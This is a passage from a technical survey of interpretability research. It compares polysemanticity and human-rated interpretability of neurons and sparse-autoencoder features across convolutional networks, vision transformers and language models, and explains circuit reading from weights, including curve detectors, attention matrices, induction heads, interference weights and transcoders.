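The best-known attempt to find superposed features in a language model used a very small one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of the neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They then trained sparse autoencoders on eight billion samples of the neurons' activations. An autoencoder of this kind approximates each set of activations x as

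x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

where dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary and fᵢ(x) is how active it is. Training penalises both the squared error of the approximation and the total activity, so most entries stay at zero on any given token.

The main dictionary had 4,096 entries, eight times the number of neurons. Bricken and colleagues argued that the typical entry was interpretable and that several entries were features that corresponded to no neuron. One author rated a total of 162 neurons and entries, using examples from the whole range of activation, and found the entries much clearer.

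This supports the idea that the model's features are directions spread over several neurons, but it is weaker evidence about how many features there are. The researchers chose each dictionary's size before training it, from 512 to 131,072 entries, and a larger dictionary can split one broad feature into several narrow ones. The 4,096 entries are therefore not a count of the model's features, although thousands of clear and distinct entries would be surprising if the model had only 512 features to represent.

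InceptionV1 also seems to have hidden features, including in its best-understood family of neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. Gorton also tested the ten curve neurons in module 3b with drawings of curves at many angles and found gaps in their coverage, which had seemed complete. Some of the features the autoencoders learned were curve detectors for the missing angles. No single neuron corresponds to these detectors, so people studying the network one neuron at a time couldn't have found them.

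Gorton also examined unit 3b:359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three entries, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. The third could have been a real feature or a failure of the method. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the double-curve entry became weaker and the two single-curve entries became stronger. That fits the view that the neuron combines two features, though a stronger penalty also changes which solutions the autoencoder tends to learn. Gorton described the work as a very early report based on examples, so it shows that superposition probably occurs in early vision but not how common it is.

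### Comparing neurons and directions in convolutional networks

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find dictionary directions in image networks clearer than neurons. They recruited 481 people online for three experiments on two convolutional classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

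In the first experiment, on ResNet50, people were right 78.8% of the time for neurons and 83.5% for directions. But some trials had a shortcut. If all the contrasting images showed monkeys, for example, a participant could simply pick the image without a monkey. Colin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with contrasting images from the same or similar categories as the strongly activating ones. The gap grew:

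| Network | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The researchers acknowledge that the matching was only partly successful, but the gap appeared in all three experiments. People also did better on directions from deeper layers, with correlations between accuracy and depth of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that dictionaries help more in deeper layers, as we'd expect if superposition increases with depth. In VGG16, however, the two correlations are fairly close, and the fact that only one is significant doesn't show that they differ.

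People did no worse on neurons from deeper layers, which also counts against a simple version of the rarity argument. If deeper features are rarer and this makes deeper neurons more polysemantic, people should have done worse on them. Perhaps deeper neurons are more mixed but respond to things that are easier to recognise, such as faces instead of textures, and the two effects cancel out.

Colin and colleagues estimated superposition by scoring how closely the directions line up with neurons, from 0 for a direction spread evenly over all neurons to 1 for a direction along a single neuron. ResNet50 averaged 0.40 and VGG16 0.45, so they concluded that ResNet50 has more superposition. ResNet50's directions were also clearer than VGG16's, but its neurons were not. If this pattern is general, comparing neurons could rank an image model and a language model in the wrong order.

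None of this shows that the two networks have more features than neurons. For each neuron in the experiment, the researchers learned a dictionary of ten directions from the 300 images that activated the neuron most, and kept one of the ten. A layer can hold ten directions without superposition, and those directions could fail to line up with neurons because the network stores its features at an angle to the neurons. The experiment is good evidence that neurons are not the clearest units in convolutional networks, but weaker evidence that superposition is the reason.

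### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of neurons

Superposition may account for only some polysemantic neurons, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out.

Chance is an alternative explanation for polysemantic neurons, known as incidental polysemanticity. Before training, a network's weights are random, so each neuron responds slightly more to some features than to others, and training can strengthen these accidental differences. Two features may then end up on the same neuron even if plenty of others are unused. Suppose 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so we would expect about five collisions. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, Lecomte and colleagues proved in 2024 that a constant fraction of such collisions can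 produce polysemantic neurons, even when neurons outnumber features.

Features could come to share a neuron by chance in a network trained on images or on text. This doesn't depend on text having rarer features, so a high rate of polysemantic neurons isn't enough to show that a network has too few neurons for its features. Retraining the network from new random weights could help distinguish the two explanations. If the sharing is accidental, different features should usually end up together, but if features share neurons because they rarely occur together, the same kinds of pair should tend to recur.

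The loss function is another possible cause. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four features, A, B, C and D, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature determines the next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Language models are usually trained on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

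If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model has a lower loss with a polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition.

Bricken and colleagues also found this in practice when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Squared error, the loss in the toy networks, doesn't necessarily make neurons polysemantic without superposition, but researchers normally train ImageNet classifiers on cross-entropy, so the argument should apply to them as well. It may explain some polysemantic neurons in both kinds of network, but it doesn't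 by itself explain why language models would have more of them.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in language models had not been tested fairly. Many researchers had concluded that neurons were the wrong unit to study by the time sparse autoencoders became common. Earlier comparisons of neurons with autoencoders had often used the outputs of MLP layers. Those outputs come after the layer's second matrix, the down-projection, so their coordinates aren't neurons in the strict sense.

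Arora and colleagues studied the neurons, meaning the MLP activations before the down-projection, in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights. They used sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the units with the most influence on this preference, then tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. The circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP outputs.

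Circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of dictionary entries. The gap closed when the researchers changed how they estimated a unit's influence. The usual method, integrated gradients, changes an activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages the effect on the output. The replacement, RelP, holds parts of the model's nonlinear operations fixed at their values for the given sentence, so a single backward pass gives the estimate. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. Ablating those neurons also removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, which suggests that the circuit hadn't missed a backup mechanism elsewhere.

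The result shows that a small set of neurons can control this behaviour, but not that each neuron has one meaning. In the pentagon example, a circuit for any one feature needs at most two coordinates, but each coordinate carries information about several features. The test sentences also follow fixed patterns and contain no Korean, so a neuron that responds to both plural subjects and Korean text would look like a plural neuron. In the Llama comparison, the autoencoders' dictionaries were eight times as wide as the activations they were trained on, so better dictionaries might produce smaller circuits. The researchers do report that further tests on two Gemma 2 language models, with a different set of autoencoders, supported their conclusions.

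A second experiment by Arora and colleagues, on a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, comes closer to showing what neurons mean. They asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method selected 257 neurons for this question. They then picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capital of a different state.

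Those 23 neurons make up only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. Even so, some of the descriptions fit loosely. A neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group to words that end in "un". The other 234 neurons could be much harder to explain.

The strongest evidence that a neuron has a clear meaning comes from one in the "say a capital" group. It is described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. For most of 50 questions about different cities, changing this neuron's activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This effect matches the neuron's description, as was the case for the base64 neuron in the one-layer SoLU model. Ruling out other meanings would also require checking what activates the neuron in ordinary text and what changing it does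 there.

Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs may also have made neurons easier to use. Llama has gated MLP layers, which multiply two sets of values together. This may let a model store more features while keeping few neurons active at once. If so, some of the difficulty researchers had with language-model neurons in 2022 came from the MLP design of the time, not from text.

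## Vision transformers: separating the effect of images from the effect of architecture

Vision transformers apply a language model's design to photographs, so they offer a broader test of whether that design, rather than text, makes neurons hard to understand. People should find a vision transformer's neurons harder to understand than a convolutional network's if the cause is the design, and find the two about equally easy if the cause is text.

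### One test for nine image models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the same test on nine image models. The smallest was GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million weights. Two were vision transformers, one trained on ImageNet and the other trained like CLIP on 400 million images with captions. They also tested a convolutional network, ResNet-50, trained in each of these ways, so architecture and training varied separately among these four models.

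They picked 84 units at random from each model, using only units from MLP layers in the vision transformers. Thirty crowd workers judged each unit. Each worker saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose between two new images. Colin and colleagues later used the same task on ResNet50 and VGG16.

People were right about 80% of the time for every model. The ImageNet vision transformer and ConvNeXt scored a little below GoogLeNet, but most differences between models were not statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that a gap of 10 percentage points would matter in practice, and they concluded that none of the differences did. They had thought larger models might do better, because a model with more units has less need to represent several features with the same unit, but accuracy did not improve with more weights or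 more training images.

Training did affect which layers were clearer. In both CLIP models, people did much better on later layers than on earlier ones, but this trend was far weaker in the same two architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel suggest that CLIP's larger dataset was responsible, but the CLIP models also had a different training objective.

The 80% accuracy applies only to the images that activate a unit most and least. When the group repeated the test on the two ResNet-50 models with slightly less extreme new images, from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply. They didn't try this on the vision transformers, so those models could be easier or harder to interpret than convolutional networks at ordinary levels of activation.

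### Right answers without useful examples

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, pointed out that a participant in this test can rule out the wrong image without knowing what the unit responds to. The researchers had tried to prevent this kind of shortcut in their earlier study of convolutional networks.

This time they measured how much the shortcut helps. They replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. If the test measured only understanding, people would have dropped to the 50% expected from guessing. Instead they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1–62.0%, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (51.3–55.9%, 1,840 trials). The intervals don't overlap, so the shortcut helped more with ResNet-50.

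Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel originally reported scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the ranking, with ViT-B/32 26 or 27 points above its baseline, depending on rounding, and ResNet-50 23 points above its own.

Another reasonable correction is to measure each model's gain as a share of the points available above its baseline. ResNet-50 had a baseline of 60%, which left 40 points, and it gained 57.5% of them. ViT-B/32 gained about 57% of its remaining 46 points, so the two models are tied by this measure. The control experiment doesn't show that vision transformers are clearer, but it means the original ranking is no longer evidence that they are less clear.

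### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that had no wrong image to rule out. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of six vision transformers and tested the dictionary entries rather than neurons. For each entry, participants saw an image optimized to activate it, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where it was active in each photograph.

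In one task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the entry to be active. The researchers scored each click against a hidden heatmap, a measure they call localizability. A click on a point with the average heatmap value scores 50, and a click on the highest point scores 100. For example, if 70% of the image lies below the average value, a point with a higher value than 85% of the image ranks halfway between the average and the top, so a click there scores 75.

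They describe 50 as chance, but a random click would average only 40 in this example. Random clicks score even lower for features confined to a small part of the image, because more of the image is below average. This puts such features at a disadvantage, so it probably doesn't explain why they did better.

In the other task, participants described the entry in their own words. A separate model that compares text with images scored how well each description matched the nine photographs. The group calls this score plausibility, and it averages 0.19 for mismatched descriptions and images. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same entry were. The group analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

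| Vision transformer | Trained on | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

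All six models are transformers that take photographs, so neither the general architecture nor the type of input can explain the 15-point range in localizability. Training probably explains much of it. Colin and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the broad pretraining that the last four models share, because models trained with captions and models trained on images alone both scored below ViT-B, which is the same size.

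Size also matters, however, as ViT-S is half as wide as ViT-B and scored 5.7 points lower, nearly as large a gap as the one between ViT-B and CLIP. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, ViT-B stayed first but ViT-S fell below DINOv3 and CLIP. The choice of entries may also have favoured the models trained on labels, because the researchers tested the three entries that mattered most for classifying each of 559 ImageNet pictures, and those models had learned to classify.

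People's own sense of understanding was a poor guide. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement.

### Capability and locality

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties of a model that predict how well people understand its features. Accuracy on ImageNet did not, and neither did performance at outlining objects or at telling which patches belong to the same object. What did was locality, meaning how concentrated a feature's activation is within the image. They measured it from the heatmap values x over n pixels:

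H(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Locality is 0 if the activation is the same everywhere and 1 if it is all on one pixel. A model's average locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A feature that is active only on a turtle's shell is easier to interpret than one spread over half the picture, where people have to guess what the active regions have in common.

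All of these results come from only six models, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, and one of those with outlining objects was −0.77. The group concludes that capability and interpretability are unrelated, but these correlations might also reflect a moderate tradeoff. The result for locality is stronger, though locality was measured with heatmaps from the same method used to score the clicks.

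Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had tested a similar idea on individual units in convolutional networks and found that units with higher local contrast in their activation maps were no easier for people to understand. This doesn't directly contradict the later result, because Colin and colleagues compared averages for whole models and used dictionary entries. Locality may therefore predict which models are easier to understand, but not which units within a model are.

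### How many features are active at once

Sparse autoencoders also offer a way to compare vision transformers with language models. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released a toolkit for studying vision transformers and more than 80 trained autoencoders and related models. They reported that a typical autoencoder for GPT-2 Small has 12 to 74 active entries per token, while theirs for a CLIP vision transformer had more than 500 per image patch. Their autoencoders for DINO, which learns from images alone, had between about 500 and 1,100, so the high numbers are not specific to training with captions.

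This could matter for superposition, since features in the toy networks shared neurons only when the features were rare. But the CLIP dictionaries have 49,152 entries, so even with 500 active at a time, the average entry is active on only about 1% of patches, which is as rare as the features in the pentagon example, where superposition helped.

The count also depends heavily on how researchers train the autoencoder. For the class token in CLIP's last layer, an ordinary autoencoder used 386 active entries and explained 65% of the variance in the activations. A top-K autoencoder, which keeps only the K most active entries, used 64 and explained 84%. With the same limit, the top-K versions explained 84–96% across all 12 layers. Colin and colleagues allowed 38 active entries per token, and most of their tokens were ordinary patches. Their autoencoders still explained 71–90% of the variance in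 six models. These counts are close to the range for GPT-2 Small, so much of the apparent gap may come from the autoencoders.

Some of the difference between image and language models could still be real. Joseph and colleagues found that their top-K autoencoders still had polysemantic entries with limits of 64 and 128 active entries, which suggests that those limits may be too low. Explaining most of the variance doesn't guarantee that the entries are meaningful. Joseph and colleagues propose that images may contain more information than text, or that methods developed for language may suit images badly.

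Patch size could be another reason for the high count. This CLIP model cuts an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and handles about 50 tokens per image, while GPT-2 can take 1,024 tokens of text. Joseph and colleagues note that dividing the count by 20 to adjust for this difference gives about 25 entries per patch. However, 1,024 is only the maximum length of GPT-2's input and doesn't measure how much a token means. A better check would be to train otherwise identical vision transformers with different patch sizes and see whether the count falls as the patches shrink. Autoencoders trained on a convolutional network would also be needed to tell whether a high count comes from images in general or only from images in a transformer.

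### The claim that vision transformers are more polysemantic

Kim, Kim and colleagues write in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* that vision transformers are more polysemantic than convolutional networks, citing three works. Two of these are Elhage and colleagues' 2021 mathematical framework, which analyses small language models without MLP layers, and *Toy Models of Superposition*. Neither compares vision transformers with convolutional networks, so the claim depends on the third, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, which covers both.

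Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, who developed SemanticLens, measure polysemanticity automatically. They take the images that most activate a neuron, use another model to convert each image into a vector representing its content, and split the vectors into two clusters. The score is one minus the cosine similarity between the two clusters' combined vectors. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars should get a high score because the combined vectors point in different directions.

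The group first crops each image to the part that matters for the neuron, but their cropping method didn't yet work on vision transformers. For those models, they approximated the relevant part by enlarging a coarse map of the activation. If these crops contain more background, the two clusters could differ because of the background, and the neuron would look more polysemantic than it is. Cropping could therefore explain part of a difference in score between the two architectures.

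Their remarks about particular networks don't suggest a simple divide between architectures either. They describe VGG-16, a convolutional network, as having several polysemantic units, and say that wider and more accurate models tend to have more specialised ones. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) calls polysemantic channels a common problem in convolutional networks and presents a way to split them into separate channels, one for each concept.

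For each layer, Kim and colleagues also rated a mixed sample of 640 neurons and dictionary entries without knowing which were which. Sixteen people from outside the field took part in a similar study. Both groups found the dictionary entries clearer in every layer. But the autoencoders worked on the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, and the "neurons" appear to be the coordinates of that stream. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about the neurons in MLP layers.

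The best direct comparison based on human judgments so far, between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, shows no clear difference in polysemanticity once the baselines are taken into account. Vision transformers may still turn out to be more polysemantic than convolutional networks.

### What comes from images, architecture and training

Some features seem to come from the images rather than the architecture. Kim and colleagues labelled about 6,600 dictionary entries from three vision transformers. In the second layer of the one trained on labels, they found curve detectors that each respond most strongly to a particular angle and together cover all angles, much like those in InceptionV1. A vision transformer has no convolution, so photographs are the more likely reason both networks learn to detect curves.

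Other features reflect the architecture. Some entries are active on particular rows, columns or patches regardless of what the picture shows, and researchers have found similar position detectors in language models. One entry in the first layer detects L-shaped corners but misses a corner that is split between patches. A convolutional network has no patch boundaries, so it shouldn't miss these corners.

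Training can change the kind of thing a neuron responds to. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, observed that neurons in vision transformers trained with language, such as CLIP, respond to semantic concepts rather than visual features. This fits the differences between CLIP and ImageNet models in the other studies. It also suggests that some of what looks special about language models could come from learning to predict or match text, whatever the architecture.

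The evidence that training affects how easily people can understand a unit is stronger than the evidence that architecture does. But the studies measured the two effects on different scales, so no one can say how much larger the effect of training is. None of these studies had people judge image and text models on the same task, so the effect of the input itself remains unknown.

The missing experiment would compare four models: a convolutional classifier, a vision transformer trained on the same labelled pictures, a transformer trained, like image GPT, to predict those pictures piece by piece, and a language model. Each model would differ from the previous one in roughly one way, first in architecture, then in objective, then in data. Differences in size need not confound the last comparison, since GPT-2 Small matches ViT-Base in number of layers, residual stream width and number of neurons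 per MLP layer.

Colin and colleagues' pointing task would work for all four models. People could look at a new picture or passage and click on the spot or word where they expect a neuron to be active. Repeating the task with uninformative examples would give each model its own baseline. Separate baselines matter even more here because guessing the right word in a passage may be much easier or harder than guessing the right spot in a picture.

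## Reading circuits from weights: convolution and attention

A trained network's weights stay the same for every input, so anyone who could read them would know how the network behaves even on untested inputs. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), one of Distill's Circuits articles, compares weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program. But a weight of 0.3 between two unknown neurons means nothing by itself. Olah (2020) argued in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that people have to understand the neurons before they can understand the weights connecting them. Convolutional networks are easier to read this way because they have neurons nearly everywhere and their weights are laid out in space.

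### Weights that form a picture

In a convolutional layer, the connection from an earlier channel a to a later channel b is a small grid of numbers. The later channel's activation at position p is

y_b(p) = ReLU(c_b + Σₐ Σ_d W_ab(d) xₐ(p + d))

where d is an offset, such as "two places to the left", xₐ is the earlier channel's activation and c_b is a constant. A 5 by 5 filter has 25 offsets, so W_ab is a grid of 25 numbers. If we colour the positive numbers red and the negative ones blue, we get a picture of where the earlier feature has to be, relative to p, to excite or inhibit the later neuron.

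The same 25 weights apply at every position and for every photograph. Module 3b of InceptionV1 has 28 by 28 positions, so without this sharing a single pair of channels would have about 19,600 separate weights.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the series, gives a simple example. Most weights into one such detector either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the opposite. Once we know that one group of weights comes from neurons that detect fine detail and the other from neurons that detect smooth areas, the grids show that the detector responds to fine detail on one side of a boundary and blur on the other.

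Many of InceptionV1's connections mix the channels into a smaller number and apply a ReLU before applying the 5 by 5 filter. Researchers multiply the two sets of weights together and ignore the ReLU in between, so the resulting picture of the connection is often slightly inaccurate.

### How the network builds a curve detector

The curve detectors in module 3b get most of their input from line detectors and from smaller, less reliable curve detectors in the previous module. *Zoom In* (Olah et al.) examines the grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros, so the later neuron is most active when short pieces of curve lie along the arc, each tangent to it.

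Neighbouring positions in this part of the network are 8 pixels apart, so a 5 by 5 grid extends 32 pixels from the first column to the last. A curve with a radius of 60 pixels turns by about 30 degrees over that distance, so the line detectors that excite one end of the arc should have a different orientation from those that excite the other end. The weights fit this prediction. When an early detector's orientation is similar but not identical to the later one's, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two line up better.

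Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc. This probably stops the later neuron from responding to textures such as curly fur, which contain small curves in every direction.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested an explanation of how InceptionV1 detects curves by building the algorithm themselves. They traced the model's curve detectors back to the edge filters in the first layer, which combine into rough lines, then into cleaner lines and small curves. Then they set the weights of a new network by hand to follow these steps, without copying them from InceptionV1. When they showed both networks artificial curves with many radii and orientations, the hand-made neurons responded in approximately the same way as the trained ones.

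The hand-made neurons should have failed if the researchers had misunderstood an essential step, so their success is much better evidence than a plausible explanation of the grids. It shows that the researchers' algorithm is enough to detect drawn curves, but not that InceptionV1 does nothing else. The trained neurons cope with the colours and textures of photographs better than the hand-made ones. *Zoom In* also mentions many smaller weights whose role its authors didn't understand, and some of those may be responsible for the difference.

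### Rotated copies

Nobody had to repeat this analysis ten times for the ten curve detectors. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that when the preferred orientation rotates, the weights rotate with it. If T rotates a feature, the grids approximately satisfy

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where the grid on the right is itself rotated. Only the angle between the two features matters. Suppose ten early curve detectors connect to ten later ones. That makes 100 grids, but if the symmetry were exact, ten of them would be enough to work out the rest.

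Convolution forces a network to treat shifted copies of a feature identically. Nothing in InceptionV1's design does the same for rotation, so the network must have learned to treat rotated copies alike from photographs. The pattern also appears when a family of rotated detectors feeds a neuron that responds regardless of orientation. For example, curve detectors at every angle combine into a circle detector, and the weight grids are again rotated copies of one another.

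The symmetry is only approximate. Some families have missing members, and the researchers chose the units with the cleanest weights for several of their examples. Symmetry also becomes less useful with depth. In the middle layers, mirror images, such as dog snouts that face left and right, become more prominent than rotated copies, so understanding one circuit explains two neurons instead of ten. Text has no obvious counterpart to rotation, so people studying language models can't expect symmetry to reduce their work in the same way.

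### Attention and its two matrices

A transformer also applies the same weights at every position. What it lacks is a fixed number for each offset. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at the position that receives information and xⱼ the stream at a position that the information might come from. Leaving out a constant that rescales the scores, an attention head computes

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

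output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV xⱼ

The query-key matrix, W_QK, determines where information comes from. The output-value matrix, W_OV, determines what the head copies from there.

Suppose a head at the word "bark" in "Dogs often bark" gives nouns a score of 2 and everything else 0, so the scores for the three words are (2, 0, 0). Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the attention weights are 7.39/9.39, 1/9.39 and 1/9.39, or 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the output-value matrix turns a plural subject into a signal of 1 and the other words into 0, the head adds 0.79 to the residual stream at "bark".

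If "They" replaces "Dogs", the scores are (0, 0, 0), because the head gives pronouns no special score, and each word gets a weight of 0.33. "They" is also a plural subject and still produces a signal of 1, but only 0.33 of it arrives. The weight on "often" has tripled, even though neither the word nor its score has changed, because the three weights must add up to one.

Both matrices were the same for both sentences, but we can't read from either one alone how strongly the first word affects the third. In a convolutional layer, we could look that number up. Convolutional networks do depend on the input in another way, since a ReLU can set a neuron's output to zero whatever the value of a particular input, but the strength of each connection stays the same.

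### What researchers can still read

Transformers without MLP layers turned out to be surprisingly easy to interpret from their weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues avoided having to interpret the residual stream by multiplying weight matrices until the product's inputs and outputs were both tokens. In a model with one attention layer, each head's product W_U W_OV W_E, where W_E is the token embedding matrix and W_U is the matrix that produces the final scores, is a table showing how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. A second table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, shows which tokens attend to which.

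These tables explained an odd mistake. One head attended from "in" and "at" back to "keep", which helped the model complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the head copies the same information from "keep" to either word. If it raises the score of "mind" after "in", it also raises that score after "at", so the model becomes more likely to write "keep at mind".

With two layers, heads can work together, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found a pair that repeats earlier text. Suppose a passage mentions "Anna Petrov" and later reaches "Anna" again. The circuit works in three steps:

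1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "Petrov", it writes into the stream that the previous token was "Anna".
2. At the second "Anna", a head in the second layer compares the current token with these records of previous tokens. They match at "Petrov", so the head attends there.
3. The second head's output-value matrix copies "Petrov", which raises the score of "Petrov" as the next token.

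The second head is called an induction head. It can work without having learned anything about Anna Petrov, and the researchers found that it also works on repeated sequences of random tokens. They could see both halves of the mechanism in the weights. The combined query-key product of the two heads gives high scores to matching tokens, and the output-value product raises the score of whichever token the head attends to.

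Text has an advantage over images here because the rows and columns of these tables are words, which people can already read. A vision transformer has the same attention matrices, but its input patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so similar tables would have no ready-made labels. Language models are harder to read by hand than InceptionV1 mainly because of their architecture, which vision transformers share.

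### Why this doesn't extend to full language models

We can't just multiply matrices through the whole model because the MLP layers are nonlinear. Suppose one feature adds 2 to a neuron's input and another adds −3. After a ReLU, the neuron's output is 2 if only the first is present and 0 if both are. The first feature's effect depends on whether the second is present, so no single number can describe it. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues concluded that they would have to understand the MLP activations, as researchers had done with the neurons of InceptionV1.

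The residual stream makes it harder to read circuits from a language model's weights. Its coordinates aren't special, so a weight from a neuron to coordinate 200 has no meaning of its own. Researchers can instead take the dot product of the direction that one neuron writes to the stream and the direction that a later neuron reads from it, which they call a virtual weight. But every layer writes to the same stream, so each neuron has a virtual weight to every neuron in every later layer. GPT-2 Small has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each, so it has about 620 million virtual weights between MLP neurons alone, five times the number of actual weights in the model.

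Many of them may also be meaningless. The pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition* shows why. That network's only job was to output each of its five features unchanged, so the ideal table of connections has a 1 from each feature to itself and zeros elsewhere. The actual table, for directions of length 1, is

| From feature | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
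| 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

The −0.81 in this table is there only because five directions have to fit into two dimensions, though a reader might take it to mean that feature 1 inhibits feature 3. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights. Finding the right features doesn't remove them, because the features still have to share the space between layers. The researchers trained pairs of larger toy networks from different random starting weights and found that the useful connections tended to agree between the two networks in a pair, while the interference weights did not. They suspect that interference may be the main obstacle to describing a whole model by its weights, though they call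 their results very preliminary.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then found an interference weight in a trained one-layer transformer. They rewrote the model's 2.9 million weights as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. It usually has little effect because other parts of the model strongly lower the same score.

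So the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance, although for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights did point to parts of Chinese characters. The researchers got a better guide by estimating how much removing each weight changes the model's output probabilities. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. But that still left nearly 100 million weights in a model with a single layer. In a random sample, about half of the weights lowered the loss on average, so even better ways of finding interference would probably leave a large number of weights.

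### Replacing the MLP layers

When MLP layers are hard to interpret, researchers can train a more readable substitute called a transcoder. This is a wide network that takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, with only a few units active at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which only describes the activations at one place in a model, a transcoder is trained to imitate what the MLP layer does to them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for language models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

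This separates two things that are mixed together in an ordinary MLP layer. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector e, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the stream. The direct contribution of an earlier feature, with activation z, to a later one is

z × (d · e′)

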